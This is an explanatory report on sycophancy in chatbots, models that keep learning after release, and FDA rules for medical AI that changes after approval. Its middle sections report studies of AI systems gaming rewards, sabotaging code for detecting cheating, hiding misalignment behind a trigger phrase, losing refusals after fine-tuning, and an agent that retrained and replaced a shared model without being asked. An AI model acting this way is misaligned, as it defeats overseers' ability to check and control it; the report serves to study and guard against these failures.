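The evidence of serious harm consists mostly of individual cases. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the updated ChatGPT to celebrate their hunger, and it did. This test shows that the model could give dangerous answers, but it is not a case of actual harm. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The post mortem suggests that the April update made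 an existing problem much worse, but leaves open how often such cases occur. A New York Times article about people who began "spiraling" after talking to a chatbot led to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions.

Cheng and colleagues cite cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, including a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. The claims in a lawsuit are allegations and do not establish what caused a death. People in crisis may also turn to a chatbot because they are already getting worse, so even a large number of such cases would not show how many the chatbot caused.

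The experiments show that flattery can shift the judgment of ordinary users, but they do not measure how often it causes or worsens a mental illness either. Their participants came from the general population, and the researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing them. To estimate that frequency, researchers would need to compare health outcomes among similar people who used more and less sycophantic versions.

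### The tests OpenAI promised

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality, even if A/B test results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to describe such updates and their known limitations in future.

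Testers can check for sycophancy by describing the same quarrel twice, first as one person and then as the other. If the model's replies support whoever is speaking both times, at least one reply is flattery, and the tester doesn't need to know who was at fault. The prompts Cheng and colleagues used can serve as another test before release.

There is little evidence that the new process works. OpenAI announced the tests in its two accounts but gave no results from them. Cheng and colleagues included GPT-5, released three months after OpenAI's promises, among the models they tested. But even a lower rate of flattery would not show that OpenAI's tests were responsible, because the training had changed too. Better evidence would be a list of updates that the tests blocked, or independent measurements of every version that passed.

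OpenAI has promised to listen to testers, but it also needs a rule for when their doubts should block an update. If some tester feels almost every new version is slightly off, blocking each one would also stop good updates. OpenAI could ask testers to record their doubts before they see the A/B results, then check over many releases how often those doubts predicted a real problem.

### The case for learning from users

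User feedback is still valuable to developers. A thumbs-down can point to a factual error, an unnecessary refusal or a misunderstood question that no test included. OpenAI says its evaluations cannot catch everything and that real use helps it find problems. User feedback also helped expose GPT-4o's sycophancy in April, within two days of the full release.

The developer's taste is not a neutral alternative either. Users come from many cultures, and OpenAI acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit all of them. A team that trusted only its own judgment could produce a chatbot that lectures people or discourages reasonable plans. Cheng and colleagues compared models largely with American opinions, so a model that matched their human baseline exactly might still give bad advice to people in other countries.

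Much of the danger comes from rewarding approval automatically. A person who reviews an answer that got a thumbs-down can see whether it was wrong or just unwelcome. With hundreds of millions of users, staff can review only a small sample, so some automatic use of ratings is hard to avoid. A developer can limit the weight of ratings in the reward and evaluate the resulting model with tests that don't depend on whether users liked it.

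## Experiments on models that keep learning after release

OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months. Some developers now retrain a model on its users' responses every few hours, and researchers have built models that change their own weights. Few commercial products learn this quickly, so most evidence about how such learning affects safety comes from laboratory experiments.

### How much released models learn today

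Most language models have fixed weights after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes that its software keeps in a separate database. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the same arrangement for agents, whose software inserts stored text files into the model's input when the files seem relevant.

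Advertising can make it hard to tell whether a model keeps learning after release. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, the company's AI chief said that it could carry information across "days, weeks, months" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). A model can do that with stored notes alone. xAI came closer to selling a model that learns continually. According to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026), the Grok 4.20 beta had a "rapid learning" architecture and would keep improving during public use. Elon Musk said that small updates would follow every week, according to iGuides' *Вышла новая версия Grok. Ответы теперь составляют четыре нейросети!* Weekly updates suggest that xAI planned to release new versions rather than let the model learn during each conversation,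 but the company did not fully disclose how the system worked.

Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported in December that the models companies use still do not learn continuously from an organization's knowledge. To address this, the start-up it profiles sells a second model that learns how an organization works and rewrites prompts before the main model receives them.

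### Cursor's retraining on live responses

The clearest public example of fast retraining is the Tab model in Cursor, a program for writing software. The model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on the suggestions users accept and reject.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

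0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Cursor's model gets a higher average reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The calculation behind each training step is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

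The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited by having fewer bad suggestions to reject.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people using Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version for significant regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

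Training also taught Composer to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model could avoid a bad score on a difficult task by issuing one. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward; otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

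Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is plausible for an agent that stops editing, but less so for harm that users don't notice. Code that stays in a project is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up given within seconds, but a security hole can also stay there because nobody has found it. If finding the hole takes a week, Cursor may have released more than 30 newer versions by then. Cursor itself reported the published gains, and they don't include a measure of how secure the code is.

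### How new training erases old behavior

Cursor has to check for regressions because training on new data can make a model worse at things it already does well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

Let *L*_old be the loss on old tasks, a number that is larger when the model's answers are worse, and let *L*_new be the loss on new ones. The gradient ∇*L* lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases. To reduce the new loss, a training step moves the weights a small distance *η* against its gradient:

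*w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*L*_new.

For a small step, the effect on the old loss is approximately

*L*_old(*w*′) − *L*_old(*w*) ≈ −*η* (∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the new training also lowers the loss on the old tasks, and if it is negative, that loss rises.

Suppose a heating program has two weights. It multiplies the first by how cold it is outside and the second by the number of people at home, then adds the results to get the heating power. The loss is half the squared error. The weights start at 2 and 1.

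| | Cold | People | Power needed | Power supplied | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old case | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | (−2, −1) |
| New case | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | (2, 4) |

The dot product is (−2 × 2) + (−1 × 4) = −8. With *η* = 0.01, the formula predicts that one step on the new case will raise the old loss by 0.08. The step changes the weights to 1.98 and 0.96, and the old loss actually rises from 0.5 to 0.583. If training continues on the new case alone, the weights end at 1.6 and 0.2. The new flat gets the 2 units it needs, but the old one gets 3.4 instead of 6.

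If the program had handled the old case perfectly at the start, the gradient for that case would have been zero and the first step would have done very little damage. But that step would have moved the weights away from the best values for the old case, and later steps could then conflict with it.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the heating program trains on both cases together, its weights approach 3.33 and −0.67, and it supplies 6 units to the old flat and 2 to the new one. The negative weight makes sense because people give off heat. The program could always have handled both cases, but training on one alone did nothing to preserve its accuracy on the other.

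Replay takes more computing time, because mixing in one old example for each new one doubles the number of examples. The developer also has to keep the old data. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patients' records for this purpose, and a company that adapts someone else's model usually never had the original data. Replay protects only what the old examples cover, and a program with two weights may not be able to fit a third case exactly.

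Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The developer can recover the old model by removing the added weights, but while they are in use, they change the model's answers and can still override old behavior.

Google Research has combined new weights with a form of replay that needs no stored data. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method, which Google presented in October 2026. The model collects new information in short-term memory during use. In an offline "sleep" phase, it transfers this information to previously unused weights, then generates practice examples and trains on a selection of them. When the model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages, it hardly got worse at the earlier ones. The other reported tests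 covered recall, factual knowledge and mathematics, and none measured whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Google has not said that any product uses the method.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

New training can also damage the safe behavior a model learned earlier. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small data set. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the damage in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer. The table shows the share of answers with the worst possible rating.

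| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 33.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 18.8% |

Nobody had tried to make these models dangerous. They probably changed in part because the training examples nearly always reward doing what the user asks, which can conflict with refusing.

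He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested the role of gradients more directly in *What is in Your Safe Data?* by searching harmless data for examples whose gradients or internal features resembled those of harmful examples. After training on 100 of the selected examples, a Llama 2 model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a person checking the data for dangerous content would have approved.

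Adding safety examples to the new data reduces the damage but does not reliably remove it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, such as "I cannot help with that", and that fine-tuning easily changes these words. They proposed penalizing large changes to the start of an answer during fine-tuning, which preserved more of the refusals in their tests. This defense depends on the developer controlling the training, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the penalty.

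The models in these experiments are old, and developers have since strengthened their safety training, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The experiments still show why testing only the new skill after fine-tuning is not enough, since a model can get better at its task while refusing fewer harmful requests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

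In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the same kind of code did not cause broad misalignment. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the deception as well as from the code. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The misaligned answers then also depended on the phrase, so a tester who did not know it would probably have found nothing wrong.

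Later work has replicated the effect. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases in some models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a very small LoRA addition was enough to cause it.

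These researchers deliberately chose bad training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a case closer to Cursor's experience. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

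Composer's reward hacks were much milder, and nothing published suggests that they had similar effects. Still, a developer who finds a reward hack has reason to test for unrelated bad behavior as well as to correct the reward.

Several defenses look promising. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples, though this requires someone to notice the misalignment first. They also found a pattern of internal activity associated with the misalignment that might serve as a warning. MacDiarmid's team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those particular tasks. The model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer learned to connect cheating with bad intentions. This defense requires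 the developer to anticipate the cheating.

### Agents that change through memory and tools

Freezing the weights does not prevent all of these problems. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, their memory, their tools or the order of their steps. The researchers call a harmful change of this kind "misevolution".

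One of their coding agents used the Qwen3-Coder model and stored records of its earlier tasks. After it had built up this memory, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. The stored records mostly showed the agent completing tasks, and the model appears to have followed their example.

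Memory can also distort an agent's goal. In another test, a customer service agent had records of refunds earning high ratings, and it began to offer refunds to customers who had not asked for them, which pleases customers but loses the company money. Users' ratings had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but through training rather than stored text.

Agents that built or downloaded tools often reused insecure ones or failed to notice malicious code in them. A tool that is safe for its original purpose might be unsafe for a later one. For example, a function that shares files by public link is harmless when used for a poster but could expose a payroll if the agent reuses it.

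Shao's team reminded the coding agent that its memories were only for reference. This restored some but not all of the refusals. A developer can also delete a bad memory, which is much easier than removing something from the weights. But someone has to find it first, and each user's copy of the agent may have different memories.

### Models that write their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data, whereas people chose the data in the fine-tuning experiments. The model reads a passage, writes down what follows from it, and trains on these notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful training material.

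A Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before learning from the passages. Training on the passages themselves raised this only to 33.5%, while training on notes from SEAL raised it to 47.0%. SEAL's notes were slightly more useful than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But when the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined. SEAL rewarded each update only for its effect on the current passage, not for keeping old knowledge.

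A newer experiment used no conventional training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights examined its own mistakes, edited some of its weights directly and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself, and the copy recovered more than 80% of the original accuracy on unfamiliar image tasks.

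The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that could test an edit to its own weights up to 20 times per session and then submit or withdraw it. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems, another added 4.0 points, and the third made no significant difference. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. In a separate procedure without an outside check before submission, the gain was only 1.1 points.

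Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model made this way. The withdrawals are encouraging because they show that the procedure can reject a bad edit, but a check on mathematics problems might not detect that a model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse.

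### A maintenance agent that replaced its own model

In these experiments, researchers asked the model to change itself, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a case in September 2026 in which nobody had asked. Irregular, the company that supplied the environments for Anthropic's hacking tests, ran two copies of one open-weights model on its own machines. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into a query language that Irregular had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

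Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly. The agent identified the model as the cause, fine-tuned it and installed the new version. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent. The instructions had not mentioned training or replacing a model.

The laboratory conditions made this outcome easier. The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means to install a new model. The model did not know the invented language, so training was a sensible repair. Agents proposed training less often when there was a clear fix in the application's ordinary code, and even capable models did not reliably complete the whole update. The experiment shows that such a change can happen during routine work, but not how often it happens in companies.

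Irregular also showed that these updates could make a model absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In a second demonstration, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier. The change affected every service that shared the model, including services unrelated to the original complaint.

The agent had arguably done its job, since retraining is a normal way to improve a model. The weakness was that its permission to fix an application also let it change a shared model. A company can prevent this by denying maintenance agents write access to the weights, or by requiring a person to approve any new model before deployment. Irregular recommends rules on whether an agent may modify the model and how to evaluate the result.

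### The case against a locked system

Never changing a model after release also has risks. A locked model repeats its mistakes until someone intervenes, and as the world changes, more and more of its inputs differ from its training data. The original Epic sepsis alarm was locked, and its alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. Attackers also learn, and they have unlimited time to find weaknesses in a fixed Go program or a chatbot whose refusals never change.

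*R2AI* (2025), a position paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues, argues that safety has to keep adapting, as an immune system does to new infections. In their proposal, a developer first verifies that a system is safe, then allows only updates that keep it within a safety margin, and repeats this for as long as the system is in use. If the system crosses a serious limit, the developer stops it and returns to a verified version.

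The argument works like a mathematical induction: a system that starts safe and stays safe through every update is always safe. In practice, no test is certain to catch a bad update. Suppose each update has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. A developer who releases an update every five hours makes about 1,750 a year, and the chance of at least one such fault is

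1 − 0.999^1,750 ≈ 83%.

Being able to return to an earlier version matters a great deal at this pace because it limits how long each fault lasts, though it does not undo harm already done.

How often a developer should update depends on how quickly the system gets out of date and how risky each update is. Suppose an outdated system causes additional harm that starts at zero after an update and grows by *d* units each day. If the developer updates every *T* days, this harm averages *dT*/2 a day. If each update also causes an expected harm of *c*, the total per day is

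*dT*/2 + *c*/*T*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*d*).

In an invented example with *d* = 1 and *c* = 50, the best interval between updates is 10 days, and the total harm is 10 units a day. Updating every five hours would cause about 240 units a day, almost all of it from the updates. If better tests cut *c* to 12.5, the best interval falls to five days and the total harm to 5 units a day. Better tests make frequent updates safer, and frequent updates are more necessary when the environment changes quickly. The formula assumes that a small update is as risky as a large one, but Cursor's small, frequent updates may each be much less risky than one that combines months of changes.

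Some people doubt that a model's weights need to change after release. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the view that a model could instead keep months of experience in its context, the text it can read at one time. The developer could then inspect what the model had learned and delete it if necessary. But stored text alone cut the refusals of Shao's coding agent by almost half, so developers would need to test the memory as well as the model.

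The evidence for caution about updates comes mostly from controlled experiments that compared the same model before and after a change. This makes the cause fairly clear, but many of the models were small or old, and some of the training data was deliberately bad. The evidence against locking models comes more from real use, such as the sepsis alarm's results in hospitals and Cursor's A/B test. It is closer to ordinary conditions, but the hospital comparisons mix the effect of the alarm's age with other differences, and Cursor measured usefulness to programmers rather than safety.

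A direct test would be to release a locked version and a regularly updated version of the same product to similar groups of users, and compare the harm over a year or more. Until someone does this, a developer can keep the locked version as a reference and run every update through the same safety tests. Those tests should cover refusals and other behavior the update was not meant to change. The developer can also decide in advance which changes to allow and how to test them, which is the approach US regulators take with medical devices.

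## The US rules for medical devices that change after approval

ContaCT is a program that examines CT scans of the brain for blocked large vessels, which can cause strokes, and notifies a specialist when it suspects a blockage. In its manufacturer's tests, it detected 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without a blockage. The FDA allowed it onto the market in 2018. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses ContaCT to illustrate a problem for regulators. The manufacturer might later want to train the program on more scans or let it use patients' medical records. Either change could make it better or worse, and the test results apply only to the version the FDA reviewed.

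The FDA traditionally authorized a locked version and required a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from untested updates. But a company that has to apply again after every retraining may retrain less often, leaving patients with an outdated version. A change plan is meant to avoid this by letting the FDA review planned changes, and the tests they must pass, in advance.

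### What the law allows

Congress gave change plans a legal basis in December 2022. The law, which appears in GovInfo's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, exempts manufacturers from filing a supplemental application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The next paragraph, which CounselStack reproduces, allows the FDA to approve a plan if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". A company therefore cannot bring a weak device to market on the promise that later training will improve it.

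Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. According to the law's text on GovInfo, only the version of a device from before its planned changes can serve as a predicate, until the FDA clears the changed version in a new application. Otherwise a competitor could compare its product with a version that the FDA had never examined.

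### The three parts of a change plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail what a plan should contain. The current edition, which the National Law Review dates to August 18, 2025, recommends the same three parts.

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, the reason for each and the performance it expects. It also states how often updates will come, whether a person or the software itself will install them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. The FDA wants a limited number of changes that the company can test.

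The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers how the company will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, release the update and tell users about it. If a new version fails a test for a reason connected with the plan, the company must record the failure and not release that version.

The impact assessment compares the device after each change with the original device and weighs the benefits against the risks, such as worse results for one group of patients. It also has to cover the combined effect of the changes, because updates that are harmless on their own can conflict.

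The company submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both. If they can't agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorize the device without it. An authorized plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A company that departs significantly from its plan probably needs a new application, and if it sells the changed device without one, the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

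### Which changes fit in a plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The 2024 edition illustrates the limits with invented devices, including these four.

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
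| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Check of feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

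In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm and finds that it can now predict instability. This might be a real improvement, but the plan contains no test for predictions, so nobody has agreed on how good they must be. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, and the company needs a new application only because it did not follow the agreed method. This requirement is reasonable because a company that could choose a new reference standard after seeing the data could choose the one that made its update look best.

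### Automatic and local updates

The FDA says it will consider plans for devices that install their own updates, taking into account the risks of the particular device. It suggests that companies limit the extent of automatic updates, and recommends discussing such a plan with the agency before applying.

The practical difficulty is testing each update on cases that have known correct answers and played no part in the training. If a device updated every night, the company would have to find new test cases every night or reuse the same ones. Reuse gradually makes a test set less reliable, because each result gives the developer, or the automatic training process, a little information about which changes score well on those particular cases. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks companies how they will prevent this.

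A plan can also allow a device to change differently at each hospital, as Epic's revised sepsis alarm does when hospitals retrain it on their own records. The company must explain which local conditions justify a change. Each hospital's version needs its own test, and some hospitals will have too few cases to test theirs.

### A worked plan for an imaging device

The FDA's example of a hypothetical device shows how the parts fit together. A feeding tube that enters the lung instead of the stomach is dangerous, so the software moves X-rays that may show this to the front of the radiologist's queue. The numbers below are also hypothetical.

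The plan allows the company to retrain the network twice a year on new X-rays from adult hospital patients. The network's structure and the list of compatible machines stay the same. The test set contains 1,000 X-rays with a misplaced tube and 4,000 with a correctly placed one, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The developers cannot see these images, and the company replaces some of them before each test.

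The pass marks use 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true differences that fit the test results. The whole interval must lie above zero for the change in sensitivity and above −1 point for the change in specificity, which allows for a very small loss in specificity. The new version must meet the sensitivity mark against the original device. It must meet the specificity mark against both the original and the latest version, because the FDA recommends both comparisons.

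Suppose the original finds 900 of the 1,000 misplaced tubes, and the retrained version finds 925. The new version finds 45 that the original missed and misses 20 that the original found. Since both versions examined the same images, the standard error of the difference is about

√(45 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.8 points.

The gain is 2.5 points, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.1 points. On the correctly placed tubes, specificity falls from 90% to 89.8%. If the versions disagree on 192 of these images, the confidence interval for the change is −0.9 to 0.5 points. The update passes both tests, so the company can release it without a new application.

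If the test set had only 100 misplaced tubes and the percentages stayed the same, the interval for sensitivity would run from about −2.5 to 7.5 points, and the update would fail. The company would then have to collect more cases, even though the new version might be as good as the old one.

The plan also needs a rollback rule, which specifies when the company must restore the earlier version. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray, so the company learns which tubes were misplaced. It checks each batch of 400 misplaced tubes and restores the earlier version if the software flagged fewer than 89% of them. If the update still has the 92.5% sensitivity it had in the test, the chance that a batch triggers a rollback is less than 1%. If the sensitivity has fallen to 85%, the chance is about 98%. The FDA's guidance is less strict than this example, since the agency only asks whether a company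 will have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

### How small losses add up

In this example, specificity fell slightly and the update still passed. Regulators allow such margins because no finite test can prove that two versions perform exactly the same, and because a small loss in one respect may be worth a larger gain in another. The margins become a problem when the next update is allowed to lose a little more.

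Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each update may be one point worse than the version before it.

| Version | Sensitivity | Test against the previous version | Test against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 89% | Passes | Passes |
| Update 2 | 88% | Passes | Fails |
| Update 10 | 80% | Passes | Fails |

Ten updates can therefore lose ten points in total, even though each one followed the rule. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when a company shows that its drug is almost as good as an existing one, which was itself shown to be almost as good as an earlier one. Feng and colleagues consider the risk greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily.

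A company can cause bio-creep unintentionally by simplifying a model to make it cheaper or easier to explain, or by retraining it so that it fits a small dataset too closely. Feng and colleagues also mention less innocent motives, noting that drug companies have sometimes changed their products to extend a patent, sell a supposedly improved version, or make comparison harder for competitors.

A test against the original version stops the decline at update 2, but it does not protect later improvements. If earlier updates have raised sensitivity from 90% to 96%, a new version with 89% still passes. Adding a test against the latest version blocks a sudden drop from 96% to 89%, but not a decline of one point per update, because each step passes both tests. The two comparisons the FDA recommends therefore protect the original level of performance better than later gains. A plan can protect these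 gains by also comparing each new version with the best one so far.

A bad update can also pass its test by chance. If the probability of this is 5% for each update, a company that submits 20 bad updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### What the bio-creep study found

Feng and colleagues tested several approval policies in computer simulations. Besides the simple comparisons, they designed a policy that tests each new version against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. It also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over any 15 time steps. If a company submits one version at each step and divides the budget evenly, a bad version has at most about a 1.3% chance of passing. A related policy gives the company more budget when it proves that a new version is better.

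All the tests allowed a margin of five points. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse in either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better in the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. In the third, the company kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of data. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

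| Policy | Slow decline | Ups and downs | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all earlier versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

In the first simulation, comparing updates with only the latest version reduced sensitivity by 7.3 points, so the device missed 73 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. Specificity fell by almost as much. Comparing updates with the original version prevented nearly all of this decline. In the second simulation, however, comparing them with the original let the device lose much of what it had gained, because almost any version was better than the weak original. The strictest policy did well in all three simulations.

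That policy also delayed good updates. When the training data kept growing, its sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the simulation, compared with 92.2% for a policy that approved every update without a test. Never updating was much worse than either, which supports the case against locking a device that could still improve a lot.

The stricter protection also depends on a stable patient population. In another simulation, conditions changed over time, so versions that were worse on average looked better for a while. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the device that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a later paper, acknowledges this limit of the earlier methods and looks for policies that control errors when the data shift.

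These results come from 50 runs of each simulation, not from real devices, so they don't show how often bio-creep happens in hospitals. The first simulation was also designed to produce bio-creep. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their strict policies cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing the device's average performance over time. As one possible solution, they suggest having experts review a device thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

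### Approval or continuous monitoring

Some critics think regulators rely too much on decisions made in advance. In *Science* in 2019, Babic and colleagues argued that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring and put less weight on plans for future changes. Their argument applies even to locked devices. A device that passed its tests can get worse because hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. For example, the surge in sepsis alerts during the first weeks of COVID-19 happened without any software update. A plan that covers only the company's own changes would not address such problems.

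Monitoring is difficult mainly because it requires correct answers, which can arrive late or never. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test that the company GRAIL was developing to detect cancer early. In GRAIL's study, the correct answer was whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. If the company updated its test every three months, it would release ten more versions before it had complete results for the first. The test also affects whether cancer is diagnosed, because a patient with a positive result will probably have more examinations, which may reveal a cancer that nobody would otherwise have found.

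Small declines take many cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 88%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 1,850 patients who have the disease. A hospital with 100 such patients a year would need more than 18 years. Fifty hospitals of that size could reach that number in less than five months if they shared their data and used the same version of the device.

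The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance, but its guidance doesn't guarantee that they will. The agency asks whether a company has a plan for real-world monitoring and, if not, why it doesn't need one. The agency also asks how the company will track wrong diagnoses that are not serious enough to count as adverse events. Missed diagnoses are easy to overlook because the doctor may never learn that the device was wrong.

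The balance between evidence before release and monitoring afterwards therefore depends on how soon errors can be discovered. For the feeding tube software, a radiologist checks every image, so monitoring can detect a bad update within weeks and limit the harm. For a cancer test, monitoring is too slow to replace strong evidence before release. Both devices still need some monitoring, because neither company can test on future patients and equipment.

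### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Change plans work best for devices with a narrow task, such as finding a misplaced tube. A generative AI device, such as one that discusses a patient's symptoms in ordinary language, can receive almost any question and may answer the same question differently on different days. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. The agency describes the paper as part of an effort to bring AI products to market faster while protecting patients (FDA 2026).

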